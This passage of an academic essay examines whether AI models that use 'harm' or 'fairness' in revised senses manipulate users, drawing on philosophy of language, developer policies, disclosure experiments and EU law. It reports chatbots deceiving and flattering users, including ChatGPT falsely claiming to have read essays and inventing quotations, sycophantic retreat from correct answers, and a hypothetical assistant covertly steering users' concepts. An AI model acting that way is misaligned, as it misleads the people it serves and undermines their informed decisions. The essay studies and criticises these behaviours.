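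Researchers could ask participants two further questions to help distinguish a new concept from a new belief or moral judgement. The first is whether the person in the story was worse off afterwards. Participants who say yes may have kept the ordinary concept of harm and come to believe that contempt always does hidden damage. The second is how wrong the behaviour was. If this rating rises while the harm rating stays the same, the assistant has changed people's view of contempt but not their concept of harm.

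The wording condition needs one more safeguard, because people might copy the assistant's usage out of trust. The researchers could tell half of that group that child-welfare specialists built the assistant, and the other half that it is an unreliable prototype. If the effect depends on trust, it should be smaller in the second half. They could also give half of the reasons group strong arguments and the other half weak ones. People who weigh what they read should respond more to the strong arguments.

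The study would need just under 400 people per condition in the final survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2). Lyu and colleagues lost about a fifth of their participants over three weeks, so this study should recruit about 500 per condition, or 2,000 in all, and more if it is meant to detect small differences between the halves of a group.

If the wording group rated the contempt stories higher than the comparison group, and the prototype worked as well as the specialists' assistant, that would be good evidence that repeated use alone can widen a moral concept. If only the reasons group changed its ratings, and mainly in response to strong arguments, an assistant's unexplained usage would be less worrying. A null result in every condition would be harder to interpret, because five days may be too short to change a concept that people have used since childhood.

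## Whether an assistant that uses "harm" or "fairness" in a revised sense bypasses its users' reason

An experimenter can make an assistant call contempt "harm" by instructing it to. Commercial assistants can come to use moral words in a revised sense through less direct means, sometimes without anyone deciding that they should.

Suppose Dana chairs a tennis club and has an AI assistant summarise members' complaints. In one, a witness reports that Viktor mocked Omar's accent in the clubhouse, and Omar adds that he laughed it off and had forgotten it by the next day. The assistant writes only that Viktor harmed Omar by mocking his accent, and Dana doesn't read the complaint itself. A rule the club's founders wrote thirty years ago lets her suspend a member who harms another, so she suspends Viktor. Her reasoning would be sound if the founders and the assistant had used "harm" in the same sense.

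### How a revised sense gets into an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict missing words in a vast amount of text, so it picks up the senses in which people already use "harm". Rudolph, Shech and Tamir's *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* describes how developers usually adjust the model after that. The developers write rules for good answers, and people prompt the model and rank its answers by those rules. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developers use its scores to train the first model to give answers that score well.

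A rule can introduce a revised sense at this stage. In 2022 Amelia Glaese and colleagues gave raters a rule against stereotypes and other "harmful generalising statements about groups of people". Rudolph and colleagues point out that the rule makes no exception for true generalisations. Raters also see only the text and cannot check whether a statement left anyone worse off, so they may take "harmful" to mean something like "demeaning to a group". The model learns to avoid such statements. If raters prefer refusals with an explanation, it may also learn to call the statements harmful, and then to describe Viktor's joke the same way. This last step is a guess, since Rudolph and colleagues do not test which words a model learns from its raters.

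They do argue that removing bias from a model is a tool of conceptual engineering. About 85% of nurses in the United States were women in 2017. If a model treats nurses as women 95% of the time, its developers can correct it by appealing to the facts. But they may want a figure below 85%, because the imbalance results from social arrangements that could change, or because it is wrong to make assumptions about a particular nurse even from accurate and stable statistics. They can't determine how much lower the figure should be from facts about nurses. An older technique, which swaps "he" and "she" in the training text, also requires someone to decide that gender associations should be broken.

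This kind of work changes the typical nurse people picture but not whom the word "nurse" applies to, since a male nurse was always a nurse. Widening "harm" goes further, because it adds cases that the word used to exclude. Rudolph and colleagues accept that changing a model's output does not automatically change anyone's concepts, but they expect the changed output to influence people much as media portrayals do. They also worry that only a few institutions can afford to train the best models, which leaves those institutions to make the choices for everyone.

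Developers may have to choose a sense of "fairness" before an assistant can answer at all. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) treat choosing a fairness metric as conceptual engineering, because the choice settles what will count as fair in practice. One of their examples is loan approval software. As with the hiring tool, equalising approval rates between groups can mean approving unqualified applicants, who in this case will default. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite simulations by Liu and colleagues. In many of these, the damage from such defaults outweighed the benefit of the extra loans. Equalising the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan avoids this problem, but may leave the approval rates far apart.

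Buijsman and Veluwenkamp want developers to justify their choice in two steps, first by defending an understanding of fairness that suits the setting and then by finding a metric that measures it. If the bank's assistant tells customers only that the software is fair, they get the conclusion but not the justification for it.

Some evidence suggests that later training affects more than a model's tone. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models, some trained only to predict text and others also trained to follow instructions. They looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They concluded that this moral structure emerges while a model learns to predict text, and that later training "selectively" rewires it. Later training could therefore change how a model classifies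 moral cases, but the finding does not show that any model has come to apply "harm" more broadly.

### What developers say about moral words and influence

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, and Anthropic says it plays a crucial role in their training. The January 2026 version says that Anthropic generally uses words like "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they normally mean.

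Anthropic's use of "harm" mostly fits this policy. It lists physical, psychological, financial and societal harms, along with reputational, legal, political and financial harms to Anthropic. Damage to a company's reputation is harm in the ordinary sense, though a reader might not expect to find it on the list. Anthropic also tells Claude not to produce anything "deceptive, harmful, or highly objectionable". Since "harmful" and "highly objectionable" are separate faults here, a model can call Viktor's joke objectionable without implying that it harmed anyone.

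Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence, giving good arguments, or appealing to emotions in ways that are accurate and relevant. An assistant that repeatedly uses "harm" in a wider sense without saying so is doing none of these. Anthropic also rules out Claude creating false impressions through technically true statements or misleading implications. If the summary of Omar's complaint is true in the assistant's own sense of "harm", it is technically true but misleading.

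Anthropic makes an exception for answers within a framework that is clear from the context. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the user can tell what kind of answer this is. The exception would presumably cover an assistant on a university's website that used the conduct code's definition of "harm", as long as students could tell. It would not cover the summary, because nothing in Dana's request or the reply suggests a special framework.

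Anthropic defines both deception and manipulation as attempts, so if nobody is trying to change what Dana believes, the summary breaks neither rule, even though she ends up with the same false belief. Two other passages come closer to her case. Anthropic says that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It also suggests treating each reply as a policy by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. If 1,000 club officials ask for summaries of jokes that bothered nobody, summaries that use the wide sense will misinform nearly all of them.

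OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its equivalent document the Model Spec. Its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of foreseeable consequences, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The account of harm covers how a model should respond to harm, but does not by itself settle whether a joke that bothered nobody counts as harm. The account of agency is more helpful, since Dana understood the complaint less well from the summary than she would have from Omar's own words.

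Users cannot infer an assistant's working definitions from documents like Claude's constitution alone. Shany complains in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic gives little context on how it uses the constitution in training and describes its more specific guidelines only briefly and abstractly. One would expect to find a working definition of "harm" in those guidelines. Anthropic also admits that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends.

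### Whether the assistant's word has the revised meaning

The discussion so far has assumed that the assistant uses "harm" in a wider sense. Whether it can do so depends on what gives its words their meaning, if they have any.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's words have their ordinary public meaning, whether or not the chatbot intends anything. Their evidence comes from human speech. If someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae accidentally says "rats", the sentence is false, because "rats" still means rats. The meaning depends on which word the speaker's mind selected and on that word's history of use. A language model learns its words from text that people wrote, so its words share that history.

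On this view, the summary of Omar's complaint is false. The assistant has misapplied an ordinary word, and Dana has understood it correctly. The university officer's report that a lecture harmed thirty students would also be false, though she may have meant something true by it.

A developer might reply that "harm" has a new meaning in its assistant's summary. Stone and Stojnić hold that apparent changes of meaning really introduce a new word with an old spelling, as when someone names a pet aardvark Napoleon. A developer that wrote an explicit definition of "harm" into a policy might have coined such a word, and an assistant trained on the policy might use it. The summary would then be true, but Dana knows only the old word, so she would misread the summary and suspend Viktor anyway. Coining a word also seems to require a recognisable act of introducing it, and thousands of separate ratings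 don't look like such an act. If the wide sense came only from ratings, the assistant is better described as misusing the old word.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that a model's words keep their standard meaning. He argues that a system produces real words if its output is sensitive to grammar, just as a person can say a correct Swahili sentence without knowing what it means. He adds that a few speakers cannot change a word's meaning by misusing it, but many can. "Beg the question" once meant only assuming what is in dispute, and now also means raising a question because so many people misused it. An assistant's mistake about "harm" could become correct if enough people copied it. The developer would then have helped change the meaning of a shared word, perhaps without noticing.

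Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all of this. They argue that when someone says a bat is stuck in the window, only her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They extend this to all words and conclude that language models produce meaningless text because they lack the right intentions. If they are right, the assistant made no false claim about Omar, since its text had no meaning.

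This is little help to the developer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a model's output can give people true beliefs, and even knowledge, so it can presumably give them false beliefs too. Their view also counts against human speakers who silently revise a word. "Boot" can mean the trunk of a car in British English, but in Canada it means only footwear. They argue that a speaker in Toronto cannot use "There is something in the boot" to talk about a car if she has no reason to think her listeners could recognise that intention. They add that her remark might be misleading, or even a lie. So on either theory, a speaker cannot give "harm" a revised sense just by having it in mind.

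The charge of misuse is harder to apply to "fair". If competent speakers accept several standards of fairness, a bank's assistant that calls the loan software fair may not have misused the word. The complaint is instead that the assistant relied on one standard without saying which, and that customers will assume it was the one they care about.

### Manipulation by a system that intends nothing

A false or incomplete statement is not always manipulation. Many accounts of manipulation require intent, which an assistant may not have, so several writers have tried to describe manipulation without requiring intent.

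Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. ChatGPT called an essay it had not retrieved "stunning", and later offered to write part of her letter, though she had not asked for help with writing. Stone and Stojnić call such flattery manipulative because it leads people to overestimate the tool and use it compulsively. They think it would be objectionable even if the praise were true. Their argument does not require the chatbot to have intentions, but it does rely on the claim that the system seems designed to keep people talking to it.

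In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and colleagues call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone. Raters usually score the answer in front of them, so training on their ratings gives an assistant no incentive to change what a user will later mean by "harm". A developer could create that incentive by also rewarding the assistant for keeping customers, if people stay longer with an assistant once they share its vocabulary.

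Christian Tarsney drops even this condition. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), he argues for holding AI-generated text to stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people. He counts a statement as deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly, with the relevant information and enough time to think. A statement is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse then. Dana would not suspend Viktor if she knew that Omar was unaffected and that the club's founders had injuries and lasting distress in mind. By this definition, the summary is manipulative, whatever caused the assistant to write it.

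Tarsney's test is easy to apply to systems whose inner workings nobody understands, but it has two odd consequences. A summary that made Dana miss a hearing by giving the wrong date would also count as manipulative, although most people would call it a mistake. And if Dana would accept the wide sense after hearing the arguments for it, an assistant that spread it by stealth would not count as manipulating her. The test therefore works better as a standard for what AI systems may output than as an explanation of what is wrong with manipulation.

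### Three explanations for the same summary

The verdict on the developer depends on how the wide sense got into the assistant.

In the first version, the developer runs a campaign to get users to adopt the wide sense, because its managers think people take contempt too lightly. In trials, users who saw an explanation often argued with it, so the managers dropped it and kept whichever wording led the most users to adopt the sense.

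In the second version, the wide sense is a side effect of safety training. The developer wanted the assistant to stop producing demeaning jokes. Raters followed a rule that called such jokes harmful, and the assistant picked up the usage. Nobody at the company was trying to influence how users talk.

In the third version, the model picked up the wide sense by accident. That sense was common in some of the text the model learned from, such as workplace training materials, and no policy or rating encouraged it.

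| Test | Campaign | Side effect | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly understood | No | No | No |
| Inducing a mistake, by the developer's own standards | Yes, if relying on a mistake is enough | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Probably | No | No |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Only if the usage serves to influence users | No |
| Carroll and colleagues' incentive test | Yes | Only if training rewards changes in users | No |
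| Tarsney's test, applied to Dana's decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kitsik's control test | Too much control | Acceptable until the developer knows | Acceptable until the developer knows |

The campaign fails nearly every test. The managers knowingly rely on users' false assumption that "harm" has its usual sense. They conceal the change because users would dispute it, and they choose wording for its effect, regardless of whether it shows anyone a reason. On the hidden-influence test, the only doubt is whether trusting a summary is a vulnerability, since people must trust summaries to benefit from them. The managers also fail Kitsik's test, because they could have persuaded people openly with the explanation they removed.

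A revised sense that arises as a side effect of training is harder to judge, because the training has a purpose unrelated to users' concepts. On Klenk's account of indifference, a system's function counts as a purpose, and this training serves to make the assistant produce text that raters approve of. The method is not indifferent to reasons if raters reward clear reasons, but it is closer to indifference if they mostly reward a concerned tone, since the assistant may then write "harmed" because the word sounds caring. Even then, manipulation requires an attempt, in some sense, to get users to think or do something, and a summary that only happens to please raters isn't one.

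The accident is manipulation only by Tarsney's standard. It resembles the case of the habitual speaker at Leo's school.

These verdicts can change once the developer learns of the usage. A company can search its assistant's output for cases in which "harmed" describes people who were unaffected, which is much easier than monitoring a counsellor's conversations. If it finds thousands and does nothing because users seem to behave better, it is now keeping the usage for its influence on them. The case then comes close to the campaign, even though the usage began by accident, at least on accounts that treat recklessness as enough for manipulation. A company that does nothing because retraining is expensive is also at fault, but for neglect.

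In the strict sense, the assistant does not bypass Dana's reason in any of the three versions, because she reads the summary, consults the rule and makes a decision. But she reasoned only about what to do with a member who had harmed someone. She had no chance to consider whether "harm" should cover a joke that bothered nobody, because she did not know that the question had come up.

At first this gives Dana only a false belief about Omar. Suppose she also starts to read the complaints themselves, and for a year sees the assistant describe people who laughed things off as "harmed". If she comes to classify such cases as harm herself, her concept has changed without anyone offering her a reason. Kitsik defines bypassing as influencing someone without providing reasons, so by that definition the change bypasses her reason in all three versions. The developer's intention affects whether it manipulates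 her and how much blame it deserves, but not whether she had a chance to judge the new concept.

### Whether any usage is neutral

A developer could object that every assistant has to use "harm" in some sense and that no sense is neutral. The ordinary sense may leave out something important, just as the ordinary sense of "rape" once excluded anything a husband did to his wife. An assistant that kept to ordinary usage in 1970 would have reinforced that exclusion whenever it used the word. Rudolph and colleagues similarly conclude that developers cannot avoid choices that involve values.

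They are right about this, but the complaint about the summary is that Dana and the assistant were using different senses and only the developer could have known, and that complaint does not depend on neutrality. An assistant that uses the ordinary sense may reinforce a bad concept, but it does not usually give its users false beliefs about what happened to Omar. The example from 1970 shows that the ordinary sense can do serious damage, but not that preventing the damage requires silence, because an assistant could have stated what the law called rape and added that many women thought the definition indefensible.

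The assistant can also often avoid the disputed word. It could have told Dana that Viktor mocked Omar's accent and that Omar says he was not bothered. This summary selects facts too, and someone might object that it makes light of the joke. But it gives Dana what she needs to decide for herself whether the rule applies.

The objection is stronger for "fair", since it is unclear which sense an assistant should use by default. If a customer asks whether the loan software is fair, she probably wants an answer as well as a table of approval rates. Any short answer will favour one standard of fairness. The assistant can still say that the software rejects qualified applicants equally often in both groups, which takes only a little longer to read than "it is fair" and commits the assistant to less.

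### Whether exposure to an assistant is like other exposure

Another defence is that everyone learns moral words by exposure. Parents rarely define "harm", and nobody accuses them of bypassing their children's reason. If the assistant learned the wide sense from people's writing, it may seem only to pass on a usage some speakers already have.

A child hears the word "harm" from many people who use it a little differently. Her grandmother says that teasing never harmed anyone and her teacher disagrees, so she can compare usages. An assistant uses the word the same way with all its users. If it summarises a million complaints a year and uses the wide sense in one out of 50, it produces 20,000 examples of that sense. The university officer writes monthly to 50 colleagues, so her reports are read 600 times a year, and her colleagues also hear the word from one another.

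A model also does not always reproduce usage in its original proportions. Rudolph and colleagues report that the images in one training set were over 33% more likely to show women cooking than men, and that a model trained on them raised the disparity to 68%. This example concerns images, and word senses may not behave the same way. Still, it shows that a model can greatly amplify a tendency in its data, so a sense that a minority of writers favour could become an assistant's usual one.

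Unlike a child learning the word "harm", Dana also already has a concept of harm and a rule that depends on it. Teaching the child the word provides a new way of thinking, but changing what the word means to Dana alters what her club's rule seems to require, and only the club's members are entitled to change that rule.

The defence partly works for the accident. A developer that looked for unusual usages and missed one is much like a parent who never noticed an odd habit of speech. The defence does not work for the campaign, because the managers chose the usage and tested it on people. Parents who tested which wording their children would accept without question would face the same complaint.

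### What the answer to "what do you mean by harm?" shows

The remaining defence is that Dana could have asked what the assistant meant by "harm". She has an advantage over Leo, since an assistant will answer at any hour and does not take offence. If it replies that it counts demeaning treatment as harm even when nobody is worse off, she can disagree, and its influence on her is no longer hidden. But people ask about a word only when its use seems odd, and the claim that Viktor harmed Omar looks normal in a summary to someone who has not read the complaint.

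If she does ask, the answer may not describe how the assistant used the word. When Guinzburg asked ChatGPT how it would judge her essays, it replied that it would read them as an editor would. When she became suspicious, it wrote, "I am actually reading them—every word", and supplied quotations that were not in her work. Stone and Stojnić point out that it had retrieved none of the essays. A chatbot produces explanations of itself the same way it produces the rest of its text, so those explanations can be wrong even when they are fluent.

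What an assistant says "harm" means may not match how it uses the word. It has learned from many dictionaries and textbooks that define harm as damage or injury, so it may well repeat that definition, but it applies the word to jokes because of its ratings. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research that found gaps between the abstract principles models state and their judgements about particular cases. If the assistant answers Dana's question with the dictionary definition, it will make her misunderstanding worse, because she will be more confident than before that Omar suffered some damage.

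The answer also does little to show which of the three versions is true. An assistant that picked up the wide sense by accident has no record of how that happened, and an assistant whose developer trained it for a campaign might give the same dictionary definition. An evasive answer would count against the developer only if there were evidence that the developer had trained the assistant to evade the question.

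Dana would learn more by asking about a case, such as whether Omar was worse off after the joke, and how the assistant knows. If it says he wasn't but still describes him as harmed, she has learned that it uses "harm" in the wider sense, without needing a definition. She could also invent a few cases of contempt with no ill effects and see whether it counts them as harm, much as psychologists do when they measure how broad a person's concept of harm is.

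If Dana objects to the word "harmed", she should not read much into the assistant's reply. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and Stone and Stojnić cite research in which many chatbots abandoned correct answers when people challenged them. The assistant might agree that "harmed" was too strong even if Omar had been in tears for a week. Her objection may correct this summary, but unless the developer retrains the assistant, the next club official who pastes in a complaint will probably get the word "harmed" again.

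## What disclosure changes and what it leaves unchanged

Dana could find out what the assistant meant by "harm" only by asking, and nothing in the summary prompted her to ask. Disclosure makes asking unnecessary, because the developer or the assistant tells users that the assistant is using a word in a particular sense, and possibly why.

The hiring tool is a good test case because whether it counts as fair depends on which sense of "fair" is used. It selects qualified applicants from groups A and B at the same rate, but its overall selection rate is twice as high for group A as for group B. Suppose the vendor also supplies an AI assistant for the firm's careers page. Ruth, a rejected applicant from group B, has until Friday to request a review, so she asks the assistant whether the screening was fair. The vendor wants applicants to judge tools only by how they treat qualified people, so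 the assistant replies, "Yes, the tool is fair." Ruth concludes that both groups had the same overall selection rate, and she lets the deadline pass.

### Five levels of disclosure

The vendor could tell Ruth more than this. The table runs from the least informative disclosure to the most.

| Level | What Ruth could read |
|---|---|
| 1. AI notice | "You are chatting with an AI assistant." |
| 2. Published definition | A document on the vendor's website defines a fair tool as one that gives qualified applicants from every group the same chance of selection. |
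| 3. Definition in the answer | "Yes, the tool is fair. By 'fair' I mean that qualified applicants from both groups had the same chance of selection." |
| 4. Reasons and both verdicts | "Yes, if 'fair' means that qualified applicants from both groups had the same chance of selection. The tool selected 80% of them in each group. The company that built it wants applicants to use this standard, because it protects people who can do the job from missing out on account of their group. If 'fair' means that both groups should have the same overall selection rate, the tool was not fair. It selected 40% of group A and 20% of group B." |
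| 5. Invitation to dispute | The same answer, followed by: "If you think the second standard is the right one, tell me why. I will use it from now on and pass your objection to the hiring panel, which can change the definition and answers every objection." |

For "harm", the fourth answer would give the verdict under the ordinary sense, which is that Viktor did not harm Omar, because Omar was no worse off. "Fair" has no single ordinary sense, so the assistant has to pick the rival standard that applicants are most likely to have in mind.

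With a definition in the answer, Ruth knows what the word means here, but she still can't work out where the two standards disagree. She could assume that the selection rates were equal, because she doesn't know that group B had half as many qualified applicants. She learns where the standards disagree only from the answer with both verdicts, which is also the first to give her a reason for preferring the vendor's standard.

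### When the influence becomes persuasion

How much the vendor must disclose to be persuading Ruth, and not manipulating her, depends on the account of manipulation.

| Account | Least disclosure that could be enough | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing, as Kitsik defines it | Reasons and both verdicts | Ruth has no reason to use "fair" this way |
| Inducing a mistake | Reasons and both verdicts | Ruth can still assume equal selection rates |
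| Hidden influence | Reasons and both verdicts | The vendor's aim is still hidden |
| Carroll and colleagues' incentive test | Reasons and both verdicts | The system still covertly serves the vendor's aim |
| Tarsney's test | Reasons and both verdicts | Ruth lacks the figures that would change her decision |
| Indifference to reasons | No disclosure is enough by itself | It depends on why the vendor chose its method |
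| Kitsik's control test | Invitation to dispute | The vendor has explained its standard but has not consulted anyone |

On the hidden-influence account, a vendor with no campaign to hide would have to disclose less. If the assistant had merely picked up one sense of "fair" from its training, only that sense would be hidden, and the assistant could reveal it by defining the word in its answer. A definition published elsewhere would rarely be enough, because Ruth would have to suspect the word before she looked for the definition. On the strictest reading of bypassing, disclosure has nothing to correct, since Ruth reasons about her decision even when the assistant says only that the tool is fair.

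Including the definition in the answer also makes Levy's defence of nudges as recommendations more plausible, because Ruth can then treat the definition as the vendor's advice on how to judge a hiring tool. The advice is weak, though, because the vendor is recommending a standard that its own product passes.

Indifference is the exception because it concerns the influencer's motives, which disclosure can leave unchanged. Suppose the vendor tries out all five versions and keeps the answer with both verdicts because it leads to the fewest requests for review. Ruth then has what she needs to judge for herself, but the vendor never cared whether she did. On Klenk's account, the vendor still manipulates her, much as the insincere politician manipulates her voters with good arguments.

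Kitsik's test is the most demanding because it requires consulting people, which includes listening to them. The vendor can meet the rest of the test by explaining what it wants applicants to adopt and why, but its invitation to object is a pretence if nobody reads the objections. Kitsik acknowledges that reformers trying to change how a whole population thinks would struggle even to reach everyone with their arguments. An assistant's developer has less of an excuse, because the assistant is already talking to the people whose concepts it may change.

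### Labels and warnings on AI systems

Telling people only that they are dealing with AI seems to have almost no effect on how much the AI persuades them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about its author. On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI-label and no-label groups differed by about 0.1 points, with a margin of error of just under two points. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages relied on facts, and Gallegos and colleagues think facts tend to persuade people regardless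 of who presents them.

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if a label attributed them to AI. Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that people followed moral advice from an early version of ChatGPT even when they knew it came from a chatbot. These findings are compatible, since someone can give an argument a low rating and still change their mind because of it.

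In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labelling AI-generated images lowered people's belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and people lose that evidence when they learn that an AI made the picture. But learning that an AI wrote an argument for a definition of fairness doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

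Disclosing the aim of a conversation works better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to win them over with facts and evidence without telling them it was doing so. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label along with the position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and its actual instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

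| Disclosure | Average rise in support for the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably didn't help because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, 98–99% knew this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. People who had read the aim and instructions argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative.

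It is hard to say how much of this would apply to Ruth. Participants learned at the same time about the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to hide the aim, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The orders to hide the aim would make almost anyone suspicious, and a vendor that was open about its aim would have no such orders to disclose. The effect might also fade as people got used to these disclosures.

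A warning can lower people's opinion of an assistant without measurably reducing its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than the unwarned group did (d = −0.18 for trust in its morals). But they were about as sure that they had been in the right (d = −0.08) and about as willing to make amends (d = 0.06). Neither of these two differences was statistically significant, although the experiment could not rule out that the warning made people less sure they had been in the right by up to about d = 0.2.

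Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure may have worked better because it stated which conclusion the chatbot would push, whereas the banner stated only that the chatbot "may" agree with the user. The two chatbots also influenced people differently. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and their warnings did not weaken that feeling.

Writing assistants are closer to the case of a repeated moral word, because they supply words that users then treat as their own. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments with more than 2,500 people, which Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues published in March 2026. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, and some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. The views of those who received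 suggestions moved almost half a point towards that side on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved. About three-quarters of the recipients called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer that the model can make mistakes, like those on commercial chatbots, did not protect them. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, neither warning participants beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards made a difference.

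These experiments measured people's opinions about policies, not what they meant by words such as "cruel". If the results extend to moral vocabulary, a school that let an assistant suggest the word "harmed" to staff writing incident reports could not undo the effect with a memo at the end of term.

### Disclosed defaults

An assistant's choice of which sense of a word to use also resembles a default, an option that takes effect unless someone changes it. Dana could have replaced "harmed" with another word, but she would have needed a reason to. Researchers have often tested whether defaults still influence people who know about them.

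In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person wants if they become too ill to say. The form covered five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. On some forms, the researchers had already ticked the answers that favoured comfort, and on others the answers that favoured prolonging life. Half the participants learned about the ticked answers before they filled in the form. The rest learned afterwards and then chose again on a form with nothing ticked.

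| When people chose | Chose comfort when it was the default | Chose comfort when prolonging life was the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing about defaults | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| A second time, after hearing about defaults | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The figures are averages over the five treatments. Disclosure seems to have removed roughly a third to two-fifths of the effect. The remaining effect is hard to explain as advice, because participants also learned that other people had received the opposite default, so Levy's account of nudges as recommendations doesn't fit it.

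The defaults did not affect answers to a more general question, whether care should aim at comfort or a longer life. More than three-quarters of every group chose comfort. The researchers suggest that these highly educated volunteers already had firm views. Similarly, the way an assistant uses "harm" might have little influence on people who have thought hard about what the word means, and more on those who have never had to decide whether it covers a joke.

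Other studies have found even less effect of disclosure. In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues set a default contribution to reducing carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. The default raised contributions, and no message significantly changed its effect, although in an earlier draft they called the result for the first message somewhat inconclusive. A meta-analysis that Paunov co-wrote pooled 19 studies and found that disclosed nudges worked as well as undisclosed ones. Only two of those studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey, and a disproportionate number concerned defaults.

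*Transparency and nudging*, a review of this research, disputes the conclusion that transparency leaves nudges unchanged. It notes that nearly all the experiments only add a message about the nudge. If participants skim the message, or are no better able to resist the nudge after reading it, the result would be the same as if the nudge still worked on people who fully understood it.

None of these experiments disclosed a change in the meaning of a word. Researchers could test this by adding groups to the experiment on "harm" proposed earlier. Every group would see the assistant call contempt "harm", but one would also see an AI notice, another a definition, and a third a definition with reasons and both verdicts. The research on labels suggests that the notice would have no effect. The definition might have more effect, because people could then treat the usage as peculiar to the assistant.

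### Weakening an influence and making it legitimate

An influence can be both strong and legitimate. If Ruth reads the answer with both verdicts and decides that the vendor's standard is better, disclosure has not weakened the influence, and she has nothing to complain about. A silent campaign to change people's concepts would be objectionable even if it failed.

A weaker influence after disclosure doesn't show that people are reasoning better. Some of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants probably spotted bad arguments because they knew what the chatbot was trying to do. Others may have dismissed good evidence because they resented being a target. As a group, those who knew the aim favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. Comparing strong arguments with weak ones, as in the proposed experiment on "harm", would help separate the two reactions.

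Influence that persists after disclosure may not be persuasion, but people may not object to it. Loewenstein and colleagues' participants knew about the defaults and could reject one by ticking another box and adding their initials. If a default still swayed them, they at least had a fair chance to resist it. The same is true of someone who knows that an assistant uses "harm" in a broad sense, does not mind, and gradually starts to do so too. Kitsik accepts that a person may reasonably prefer not to spend time on the justification for every revised concept. Disclosure lets people make that choice themselves instead of having the developer make it for them.

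There is some evidence that people care about disclosure. In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, telling shoppers about a pre-packed, climate-friendly grocery cart substantially affected whether they found it acceptable. But *Defaults at Work* cites several studies in which disclosing a nudge did not change people's sense of autonomy. Neither finding establishes what is legitimate, since people can accept treatment they ought to resent, and a manipulated person may feel free.

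### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for transparency and manipulation. The transparency duties are in Article 50, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The article also covers deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

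All these duties concern where content comes from. The vendor can comply by showing Ruth an AI notice, the disclosure that made no difference in the experiments. Article 50 does not require the vendor to explain what "fair" means in the assistant's answers or what the vendor wants applicants to think. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a better model in the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how they chose whom to target. Those rules do not apply to chatbots, but a similar rule could require the vendor to disclose that it is promoting a standard of fairness.

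Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems outright. The ban has four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
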